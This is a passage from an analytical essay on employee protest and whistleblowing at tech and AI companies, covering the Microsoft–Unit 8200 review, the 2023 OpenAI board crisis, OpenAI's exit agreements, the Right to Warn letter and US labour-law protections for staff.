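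On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft ordered a new review nine days later. Protesters then set up a camp on its campus and, on 26 August, occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company dismissed four employees that week.

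On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, and he thanked the newspaper for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself because of its customer privacy commitments. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli government. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

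Smith gave the credit to journalism and none to the protests. He had an obvious reason to do so, because rewarding the occupation of an executive's office could encourage another. The dates partly support him, since employees had protested for about a year without changing the contract, and the company opened its new review within days of the article. But the protests had kept the subject in the news, and people inside Microsoft had given the reporters documents. The dismissed employees did not get their jobs back. In November, Microsoft added an option to its internal reporting system for concerns about how its technology is developed and used.

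### Which demands succeeded, and who paid

| Case | Main demand | What the company did | How long the change lasted | What happened to the leading critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven | Cancel the contract, never build warfare technology | Let the contract lapse, banned AI for weapons | Ban ended in February 2025 | About a dozen resigned |
| Google, walkout | End forced arbitration, put staff on the board | Ended forced arbitration for full-time staff | Federal law now protects part of it | Two organisers alleged retaliation and left |
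| Google, border agency | End the work | No concession | – | Dismissals, then private settlements |
| Google, language models | Let the paper appear, explain the review | Refused, later changed some procedures | – | Both team leaders lost their jobs |
| Google, Nimbus | Cancel the contract | Kept it | – | 28 to about 50 dismissals |
| Amazon, climate and pandemic | Climate plan, safer warehouses | Net-zero pledge for 2040 | Still in force | Two dismissals, then back pay |
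| Microsoft, Israeli military | End the contracts | Cut off some services to one unit | In force, but the customer moved its data | Dismissals from 2024 to 2025 |

The companies gave in when it cost them little. Google's Maven contract was tiny, arbitration reform cost Google little, and Microsoft kept most of its Israeli business. Amazon's net-zero pledge was expensive, but its deadline was 21 years away. None of the three companies gave employees a permanent say in decisions, such as a board seat or a right to see military contracts, so employees had to start over in each new dispute.

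The gains that lasted best were protected by something outside the company, as the 2022 law did for arbitration. Google's weapons pledge depended on its leaders' continued support, so they could remove it with a blog post once the political climate and the market for military AI had changed.

Thousands of employees signed letters, and those who did nothing more were mostly safe. Companies dismissed employees who organised, disrupted an event or collected evidence. Each time, they gave a reason related to conduct, such as data security, misuse of a tool, breach of policy or disruption. Some of these reasons were true, since employees did occupy offices and interrupt speeches. An outsider can rarely tell whether the company would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for the same act, and the settlements at Google and Amazon meant that no judge decided the question.

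Better protection against dismissal would have helped Cunningham, Costa and perhaps Spiers, who lost their jobs while organising. It is much less clear that it would have changed the decisions about AI, because in three cases at Google the concern had already reached people with authority. Executives had discussed the danger of Maven before their staff knew of it, research managers had read Gebru's paper, and lawyers had described the weak terms of Nimbus in advance. Microsoft's leaders, by contrast, said they lacked the facts, and they acted when employees' documents reached them through a newspaper.

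## OpenAI, November 2023: staff threaten to leave and the board gives way

At Google, people with authority often heard warnings about AI but mostly carried on as before. OpenAI's board acted on complaints from senior staff in November 2023 and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost every employee then threatened to leave, and he had his job back in less than five days. This protest was far more powerful than any at Google, Amazon or Microsoft, and the staff directed it against the body whose job was to restrain the company.

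The board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The directors' first duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, even if the business suffered or failed as a result. In autumn 2023, three of the six directors worked for the company. They were Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The three independent directors were Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, founder of the question-and-answer site Quora.

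### From Murati's screenshots to the board's vote

Much of what the directors learned came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had first complained to Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of grievances that she wrote in September 2022. She told Altman that constant panic over projects and people was causing chaos, and asked him to bring his worries straight to her. She later gave Sutskever screenshots and other material. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it unfeasible until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority.

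Sutskever took his worries to the independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded, Sutskever said he had sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

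Sutskever was a co-founder, a director and one of the best-known AI researchers in the world. If even he felt he had to raise his concerns secretly, then scarce skills and high rank are not enough to remove the fear of speaking up.

Little of the complaint was about a dangerous model. Murati testified that her concerns were entirely about management. But one episode did involve safety procedure. According to Futurism, she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells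 them. At the trial in May 2026, Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people they named. He admitted under oath that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model discussed in the memo, had gone through the safety board. He also said the process that led to the dismissal was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

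### The five days

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the document that dismissed Altman. Sutskever told him on a video call the next day. The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Brockman as a director and made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal moments before the announcement.

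OpenAI's executives soon told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would betray its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her answer followed from the nonprofit's purpose, but it was frightening for employees to hear. Sutskever testified that she might be right in some extreme circumstances, but not in these. He also said that the directors held very brief talks that weekend about a merger with Anthropic, a rival lab, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

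On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming platform Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked whether to send the board a letter from the employees, Murati said it would make no difference because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

The letter became public on Monday. The signatories called on every director to resign and on the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. This wording did not commit anyone to leaving. About 500 people signed at the outset and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023).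 The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever also signed, three days after he had dismissed Altman.

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held out through Monday and gave way late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former technology chief at Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined him. The departing directors had insisted on an investigation of the allegations and on a board independent enough to oversee it. But Altman had discussed the new members closely with his allies, and he had texted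 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to propose this same board, with Taylor in charge of the investigation.

OpenAI published a summary of the review's findings in March 2024. The law firm that carried out the review concluded that trust had broken down, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that worries about product safety had not driven the board's decision. OpenAI has not published the full report. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that her main concern was that the public had not learned what really happened.

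### Why the threat worked

Threatening to resign usually puts a person's income at risk, but Microsoft removed much of that risk for OpenAI's staff. Nadella testified that within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff, The American Bazaar reported. Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and shares would cost nearly $25 billion. That averages about $32 million each for 770 people, though the real amounts were very uneven. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of a position for every employee. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, then publicly promised them matching pay. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, made a similar offer to any OpenAI researcher who resigned, according to CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*.

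Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to Thrive Capital, a venture-capital firm, and possibly to other investors, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to end in early December, that no money had yet changed hands, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive had put its investment on hold within hours of the dismissal and suggested it would go ahead only if he returned. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees' holdings would have been worth more than $10 million each.

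In the first section's model of speaking up, B is the value an employee places on changing the decision. The share sale raised B because it added her own payout. Suppose she expected $2 million from the sale (an invented figure). Each percentage point that the letter added to the chance of Altman's return was then worth $20,000 to her, whatever she thought of him as a manager. Her own signature added almost nothing to that chance, but signing had almost no downside. Refusing might hurt her if Altman came back, because he could easily find out which 23 employees hadn't signed.

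Finally, the directors could not have replaced the people who were threatening to leave. They included nearly everyone who knew how to build and run OpenAI's models, and without them, as research scientist Noam Brown put it, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". The letter against Project Maven, by contrast, had come from a small share of Google's staff.

It is unclear how many staff would have left. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays a Business Insider report in which a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Many staff did not want to work for Microsoft, and some doubted that it would honour a verbal promise on pay. But the directors had no safe way to test the threat. Even if only one signatory in three had meant it, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people at once.

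### Pressure to sign

Some employees signed reluctantly. Colleagues phoned and messaged people who hesitated, and Best of AI, summarising the Business Insider report, says many felt pressured. Brockman's wife pleaded with Sutskever at the office to reconsider. The employees' accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and nobody has counted how many would have refused in a secret ballot. The 97% figure is therefore better evidence of how dangerous the threat looked to the directors than of what staff thought of Altman.

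Executives were also involved in the letter. Altman and Murati had discussed when to send it, and Murati called it "our petition" in a message to Scott. Yet according to Particle News, Murati testified that employees pushed for Altman's return on their own. Both may be true, because executives can make use of anger that employees already feel.

### Did staff override the board or correct it?

One reading of these events is that employees with a great deal to gain overrode the only body that could put humanity's interests before the company's. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and detailed complaints from two of his most senior colleagues, yet it lost within five days. This reading explains the size of the revolt and why the signatories demanded the directors' removal and Altman's return rather than an inquiry. Later events give it some support. Murati testified that the problems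 with Altman continued after his return. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees the new directors putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors, and little chance of another dismissal.

The other reading is that staff corrected a board that had removed a successful leader without explaining itself. The signatories complained, correctly, that the directors had never given any written evidence, although the directors had Sutskever's 52 pages. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification. She testified that the process was not transparent and that people could not trust it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, "and she didn't realize that ...". Toner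 laid part of the blame on Murati for not telling her team that her own conversations with the board had helped bring about the dismissal.

So the complaint had reached the board, but nobody told the staff about it. This explains why hardly anyone defended the directors. It explains less well why employees demanded Altman's return before they knew what he had done, instead of first asking for the board's reasons.

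The staff also had outside support. Investors were working for Altman's return and discussing legal action, and the letter relied on Microsoft's offer of jobs. On Sunday night Murati still thought a letter from employees would make no difference. By Tuesday Sutskever had changed sides, and the investors had kept up their pressure. These causes can't be neatly separated, but the same letter would have been much easier to resist if no other employer had offered to hire the people who signed it.

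OpenAI probably has records that could help to decide between the two main readings. Because 97% of staff were on the list, the order in which they signed would be more useful than a comparison of those who signed with those who did not. If people with large holdings in the share sale signed in the first hours and people with few or no shares signed late, money mattered a good deal. If new recruits without shares signed just as early, the board's silence is the better explanation. The law firm's full report would show how strong the case against Altman was, and so whether a proper explanation might have won staff over.

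Owning shares does not determine what each person does. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman even though his vested shares were worth about $4 billion, based on figures from an OpenAI executive that Siegler relays from The Information. He testified that he had not worried about losing them and that he signed the letter to save the company from destruction, according to Fortune (2026). One of the twelve former employees who backed Musk's case in a 2025 court filing had much of his savings in OpenAI equity, according to Fortune (2025).

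Staff most likely sided with Altman for both reasons. The directors explained so little that staff had no grounds to support them, and the share sale and Microsoft's offer gave staff strong reasons to support him.

### Power and caution

OpenAI's staff had unusually strong job security that week. They had a standing offer of the same pay elsewhere, and the company could not realistically have punished 747 of its 770 employees. They spoke up almost at once and got the board to reverse its decision, but that decision had been an act of oversight.

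Workers who can force a decision will use that power to get what they want, which may not be the cautious option. At Google in 2018, staff wanted the company to give up a contract. At OpenAI, they wanted their chief executive back, along with a share sale that depended on him. Whether this counts against unions in general is a separate question, since a union would bargain under rules that a weekend petition lacks. But staff at any lab that pays them in shares have a financial reason not to sign a letter calling for a launch to be delayed, whereas the 747 who signed the OpenAI letter were asking for something that would protect their money.

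## OpenAI's exit agreements and the call for a right to warn, 2024

In November 2023, the prospect of selling their shares gave OpenAI's employees a reason to want Altman back. On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that the company had also been using shares to keep former employees from criticising it. OpenAI abandoned most of this practice within a week. Several of its best-known safety researchers left around the same time. In June, a group of current and former staff called on frontier labs to let workers warn the public about dangerous AI.

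### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell shares to investors. Employees generally assumed that vested equity belonged to them, just as their past salary did.

Departing OpenAI employees received a general release of legal claims against the company, along with a non-disparagement clause. According to Vox's report, the central passage of which the blogger Willison reproduced, former employees could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

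Under the company's rules, leavers had 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their shares. But in two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one person asked for another week, an OpenAI representative insisted on the deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". The secret agreement offered leavers only the equity they had already earned in return for signing.

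One former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers. He would still own his equity, but he might never be able to sell it.

The founding documents of the company that held staff equity also let it reduce the vested holdings of people OpenAI dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". A researcher who angered her managers could therefore lose pay she had already earned as well as her job, which made L, the loss from retaliation in the first section's model, much larger.

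### Why a threat could work without being carried out

OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and Vox did not report a case in which it had. The threat could still keep people quiet. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a departing employee has $2 million in equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel it if she criticised the company. Her expected loss from speaking out is $100,000, and few people would give up that much to publish a criticism.

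Secrecy made it hard for her to learn that the real risk might be lower. Former employees could not openly compare experiences, so OpenAI's record of never carrying out the threat did little to reassure them. Because most people signed, the company also seldom had to decide whether to punish a refusal.

Outsiders could not easily tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed an agreement. A forum reader asked William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, whether he could "confirm or deny" having signed any NDA. Anyone who had signed the agreement would have broken it by answering yes. In a discussion that simeon_c started on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter said that people under such agreements tended to share almost nothing about the company because they found the legal limits hard to judge.

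### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

simeon_c had started the discussion to ask whether donors should compensate Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most tasks at least as well as a person.

He refused to sign the exit agreement, even with most of his family's wealth at stake. In the discussion he said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he did not yet know what he would say and was a little afraid of media attention. Refusing left him free to give his opinions, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing company secrets.

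Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his vested equity, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. Many accounts wrongly say he gave it up. He had no way of knowing he would keep it when he refused to sign the exit agreement, and he expected to lose the money.

### What the executives knew

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report. Gizmodo quoted him as writing about the equity provision that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

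Vox then published documents with the executives' signatures. Kwon had signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day condition in plain language. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. Altman had signed the founding documents of April 2023, which gave OpenAI wide powers over employees' equity. Vox asked how those clauses could have got there without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

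Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents but does not prove that he had read every clause or knew how his staff were using them. Kwon's position is harder to defend because the letter he signed stated the threat openly.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court in April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the exit agreements, Fortune reported. Markov was supporting Musk's lawsuit and worked for Anthropic, a competitor. The jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle what Altman had known.

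### How OpenAI released its former staff

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to its former employees. It promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an agreement, and not to enforce the non-disparagement clause, as NBC Los Angeles reported. It also said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers.

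Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI excluded mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter, later wrote that this exception applied to Sutskever and probably to Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI. She also found that people who had signed before 2019 did not always receive the letter, but could get a release by asking.

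OpenAI had not yet promised to let its critics take part in tender offers. In June, CNBC reported that the company would treat current and former employees alike when they sold shares.

OpenAI conceded in six days, under pressure from the press and its own staff. Like Google with Project Maven, it sacrificed little by conceding. It gave up a power it said it had never used, and it did not have to delay a model or cancel a product.

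### The departures of Sutskever and Leike

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned on 14 May, three days before Vox's report. They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years.

Sutskever's position had been uncertain since his failed attempt to remove Altman, according to Business Insider, and he left without publicly criticising OpenAI. Leike stayed silent until the Friday, when he wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes a TechCrunch report in which a member of Leike's team said OpenAI often refused the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the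 team that week and moved some of its members elsewhere. In reply to Leike, Altman agreed that the company had more to do.

Leike ran the team and dealt with the leadership directly, so he did not need a better channel for his concern. He had lost an argument about resources. A binding promise of the 20% might have given him more computing power, but protection from dismissal would not have.

More safety researchers left that summer. Fortune (2024) reported that, by Kokotajlo's count, the number of people working on the safety of future AGI fell from about 30 to about 16. He did not think they had coordinated their departures and described them as "individually giving up". But Kokotajlo was a critic interpreting other people's decisions, and John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August, said he was not leaving for lack of support for safety research.

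Whatever the reasons for these departures, they illustrate Hirschman's worry about exit, because OpenAI lost many of the people most likely to object to its next decision. They also left one at a time, so the company never faced a joint threat to resign like the one that had brought Altman back.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. In an interview that June, he said he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep its most important secrets from foreign governments. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board. The company then reprimanded him for doing so.

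OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking information. By his account, the leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had sent to outside researchers for comment. He said it contained nothing confidential and that colleagues often shared such material. He said OpenAI had told him explicitly that it would not have fired him if not for the security memo. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

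OpenAI gave a different account to The New York Times in July. A spokeswoman said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She disputed his description of OpenAI's security, referring to a breach in early 2023 that she said the company had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. Aschenbrenner may have had a different incident in mind.

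As with the dismissals at Google and Amazon, an outsider cannot decide between the two accounts without at least seeing the written warning and the records of the leak investigation. His memo did reach the board, which was supposed to oversee the executives, and he lost his job within months. Whether the board changed anything because of the memo is unknown. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals in 2026 raised many of the same questions.

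### Early evidence from interviews

Concern about safety extended beyond a few people at OpenAI. The consulting firm Gladstone AI interviewed more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a study commissioned by the US State Department. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported the results in TIME in March, two months before the exit agreements became public.

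One employee described a lab that was lax about safety and did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain the AGI it expected to build soon. The study also found that many technical staff privately thought their lab's security was too weak to stop a determined thief.

Many of these people had considered going public. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that they expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. A law might protect a whistleblower's salary, but it cannot make colleagues include her in planning the next model.

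The interviews show that such worries existed, but not how common they were. Gladstone did not name the speakers or their companies, and TIME's account does not give the number of lab employees among the 200. Gladstone, which was arguing for stronger government action, also chose the excerpts. People with serious worries may have been more willing to talk to Gladstone. The four companies did not immediately respond to TIME.

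### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that these companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Employees could share this information themselves, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection because it mostly covers illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. Later laws have narrowed this gap.

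The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff take their concerns to the same bodies and to the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
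4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, were anonymous. Nanda, at DeepMind, was the only named signatory still working at one of the labs. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

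In remarks reported by Futurism, Hilton argued that the public should care about engineers' contracts because AI companies mostly reassure people with voluntary promises. Outsiders have no good way to check whether a company is keeping those promises, he said, but employees who can speak without fear provide that check.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline. But a company-run hotline met only part of the second principle, which also called for access to regulators and an independent organisation.

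The fourth principle was the most controversial, because companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A leak could let a rival copy a design or a criminal exploit a weakness. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that staff who claimed a right to disclose confidential material would lose their colleagues' trust. Product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive discussions, and the researchers would learn less about the risks.

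The signatories had partly anticipated this. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders also distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Publishing the minutes of a meeting about a skipped safety test, for example, would not help a competitor build the model.

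That addresses the worry about competitors better than it addresses Achiam's point about trust. The letter also left open who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. If each employee decides alone, managers cannot know what will stay private, but if the company decides, the fourth principle offers employees little protection.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

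In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting wrongdoing and required them to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law.

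The complaint could have had more force than the June letter because the SEC can fine a company, while the letter's signatories could only ask for promises. But the complaint was about access to a regulator, not the safety of a particular model. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make reports for which the law forbids retaliation, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

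### What changed for leavers and for staff

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024 and has since expanded it. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company also stopped requiring new hires to work for a minimum period before any of their equity vests. A new employee therefore loses less if the company dismisses her early.

Former employees seem to speak more freely. Twelve of them filed the brief that supported Musk's case. In July 2026, a former researcher named Ho discussed the poor economics of AI labs with Fortune (2026) while he still held vested OpenAI equity that he could not sell. But he was talking about business, which may be a safer subject than a hidden danger in a model.

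There is less evidence about current employees, and it is less encouraging. No published survey compares how free they felt to speak before and after the changes of 2024. They also have more to lose than former employees, because the 2024 reforms protected equity they had already earned but not the much larger amounts that many of them could expect to earn by staying. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Quartz.

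## What the law protects, and the reporting channels labs must run

OpenAI gave up its harshest exit terms in 2024 under public pressure, without a court order. A right that a court will enforce is harder to take back than a voluntary concession. By late 2026, employees of frontier labs had several such rights, depending on where they worked and what they wanted to say. American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. California protects some staff who report catastrophic dangers and requires large labs to run an anonymous reporting channel for them. British and European laws protect a wider group of people. By early November 2026, Congress had not passed an AI whistleblower bill introduced in May 2025.

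### Acting together under American labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that a Baltimore employer had broken the law by dismissing seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop.

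Employees act in concert when two or more of them act together, or when one speaks for others or tries to win their support. A researcher who complains only about her own bonus is acting alone. Employees need very little formality to act in concert, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that two of them standing behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough. To be protected, their action must also concern pay, hours or other conditions of work. They can still lose protection through their conduct, for instance by sabotaging equipment.

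The Act does not cover supervisors. Congress excluded them in 1947, after the Supreme Court had allowed foremen at the car maker Packard to unionise. Employers had argued that the people who hired and disciplined staff for them owed them loyalty. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, promote, reward or direct other employees, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight, even if they hold only one of these powers. The courts later excluded managers who make company policy, for much the same reason.

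A research lead who can hire people therefore has no right to concerted activity, but a scientist who supervises nobody does, even if she is paid more. The people with the easiest access to lab leadership tend to have the least protection under this law. Staff could also lose their rights if they are given more formal power. In 1980 the Supreme Court decided that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively controlled courses, grading and admissions standards. By the same reasoning, researchers with a binding vote on model releases might count as managers too.

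### Dangers to the public and dangers at work

The Act deals with disputes between employers and workers, so a warning about a product usually falls outside it. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. They were in a dispute over their contract at the time, but the leaflets did not mention it.

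The labour board has applied similar reasoning to safety. In 2004 it ruled against two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a care home to a state hotline, because they were worried about the residents, not their own working conditions. Nurses who complain about short staffing have a stronger claim to protection, since a shortage makes their own work harder as well as endangering patients.

Astral Codex Ten lists several AI safety issues that might qualify in the same way, including the staffing of safety teams, audits and whistleblower protection. Its strongest candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, because this would also automate the researchers' jobs. But it doubts that staff could treat the destruction of the world as a deterioration in their working conditions. On its account, a general disaster counts only if it would harm working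 conditions more than it harmed everything else. (This is a blogger's summary of the law, and no court has ruled on such a claim.)

### Two letters from the same three researchers

Suppose a lab cuts its safety testing team from 30 people to 18 and keeps the same launch dates. Three testers, none of whom supervises anyone, write to the head of research. They say they are working until midnight and cannot finish tests the company holds them responsible for, and they ask the company to restore the jobs it cut.

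The Act protects this letter because three employees wrote it together about their workload. If the lab dismissed them for it, they could file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. The board's prosecutor would have to show that the lab knew about the letter and that hostility to it contributed to the dismissals. The lab could still win by proving it would have dismissed them anyway, perhaps for a breach of data security. If the lab lost, it would normally have to take them back and pay their lost wages.

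The three could also stop work entirely. The lab could not dismiss them for striking over their workload, but it could hire permanent replacements. Replaced strikers must wait for a vacancy, which may feel much like dismissal. According to Astral Codex Ten, this risk is small for frontier researchers because labs would struggle to replace many of them at once. Refusing only some duties is riskier. The board regards this as a partial strike, which the Act does not protect, since employees may not stay on full pay while choosing which tasks to do. The lab could therefore dismiss a tester who refuses to work on one model but carries on with her other work.

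Now suppose the same three write that a finished model could help attackers shut down hospital networks, and that the lab should not release it. Although they are still acting together and the danger is far more serious than late nights, their letter is about the public, so the Act probably doesn't protect them. Unless another law applies, the lab can dismiss all three. They can lawfully strike over the release, but the lab can then dismiss them for striking.

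They would have a better case if the release affected their own work, for example if managers had ordered them to sign a test report they believed to be false, or put them on permanent call to deal with the attacks. A complaint about either would be about working conditions. But a single line about overtime at the end of a letter on hospitals might not persuade the board.

Staff who fear that a model is dangerous therefore have a legal reason to write about staffing rather than the danger. That may protect their jobs, but it also makes it easier for leaders to answer the complaint by hiring more testers and still releasing the model on time.

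### The labour board in 2026

An employee with a claim of this kind must file a charge with the board within six months and cannot go straight to court. The board's General Counsel, who acts as prosecutor, then decides whether to pursue the charge, and the courts will not review a decision to decline it. How well the right protects employees therefore depends heavily on who runs the board.

For most of 2025 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) had too few members to decide cases, after President Trump dismissed one of them, Gwynne Wilcox. It regained a quorum on 7 January 2026, according to the NLRB's *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026). Since 7 August it has had three Republican members and one Democrat. The Republicans have the three votes that, according to Troutman's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026), the board by custom needs to overturn an important precedent.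 Before this majority arrived, the precedents employers were watching included those on the scope of protected activity, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Board Is Back* (2025).

Troutman also expects the board to revisit its standards for severance agreements. In 2023 the board ruled that employers may not offer ordinary employees severance terms that broadly forbid criticising the company. If it reverses that ruling, people who leave a lab will lose one of their arguments against clauses like OpenAI's.

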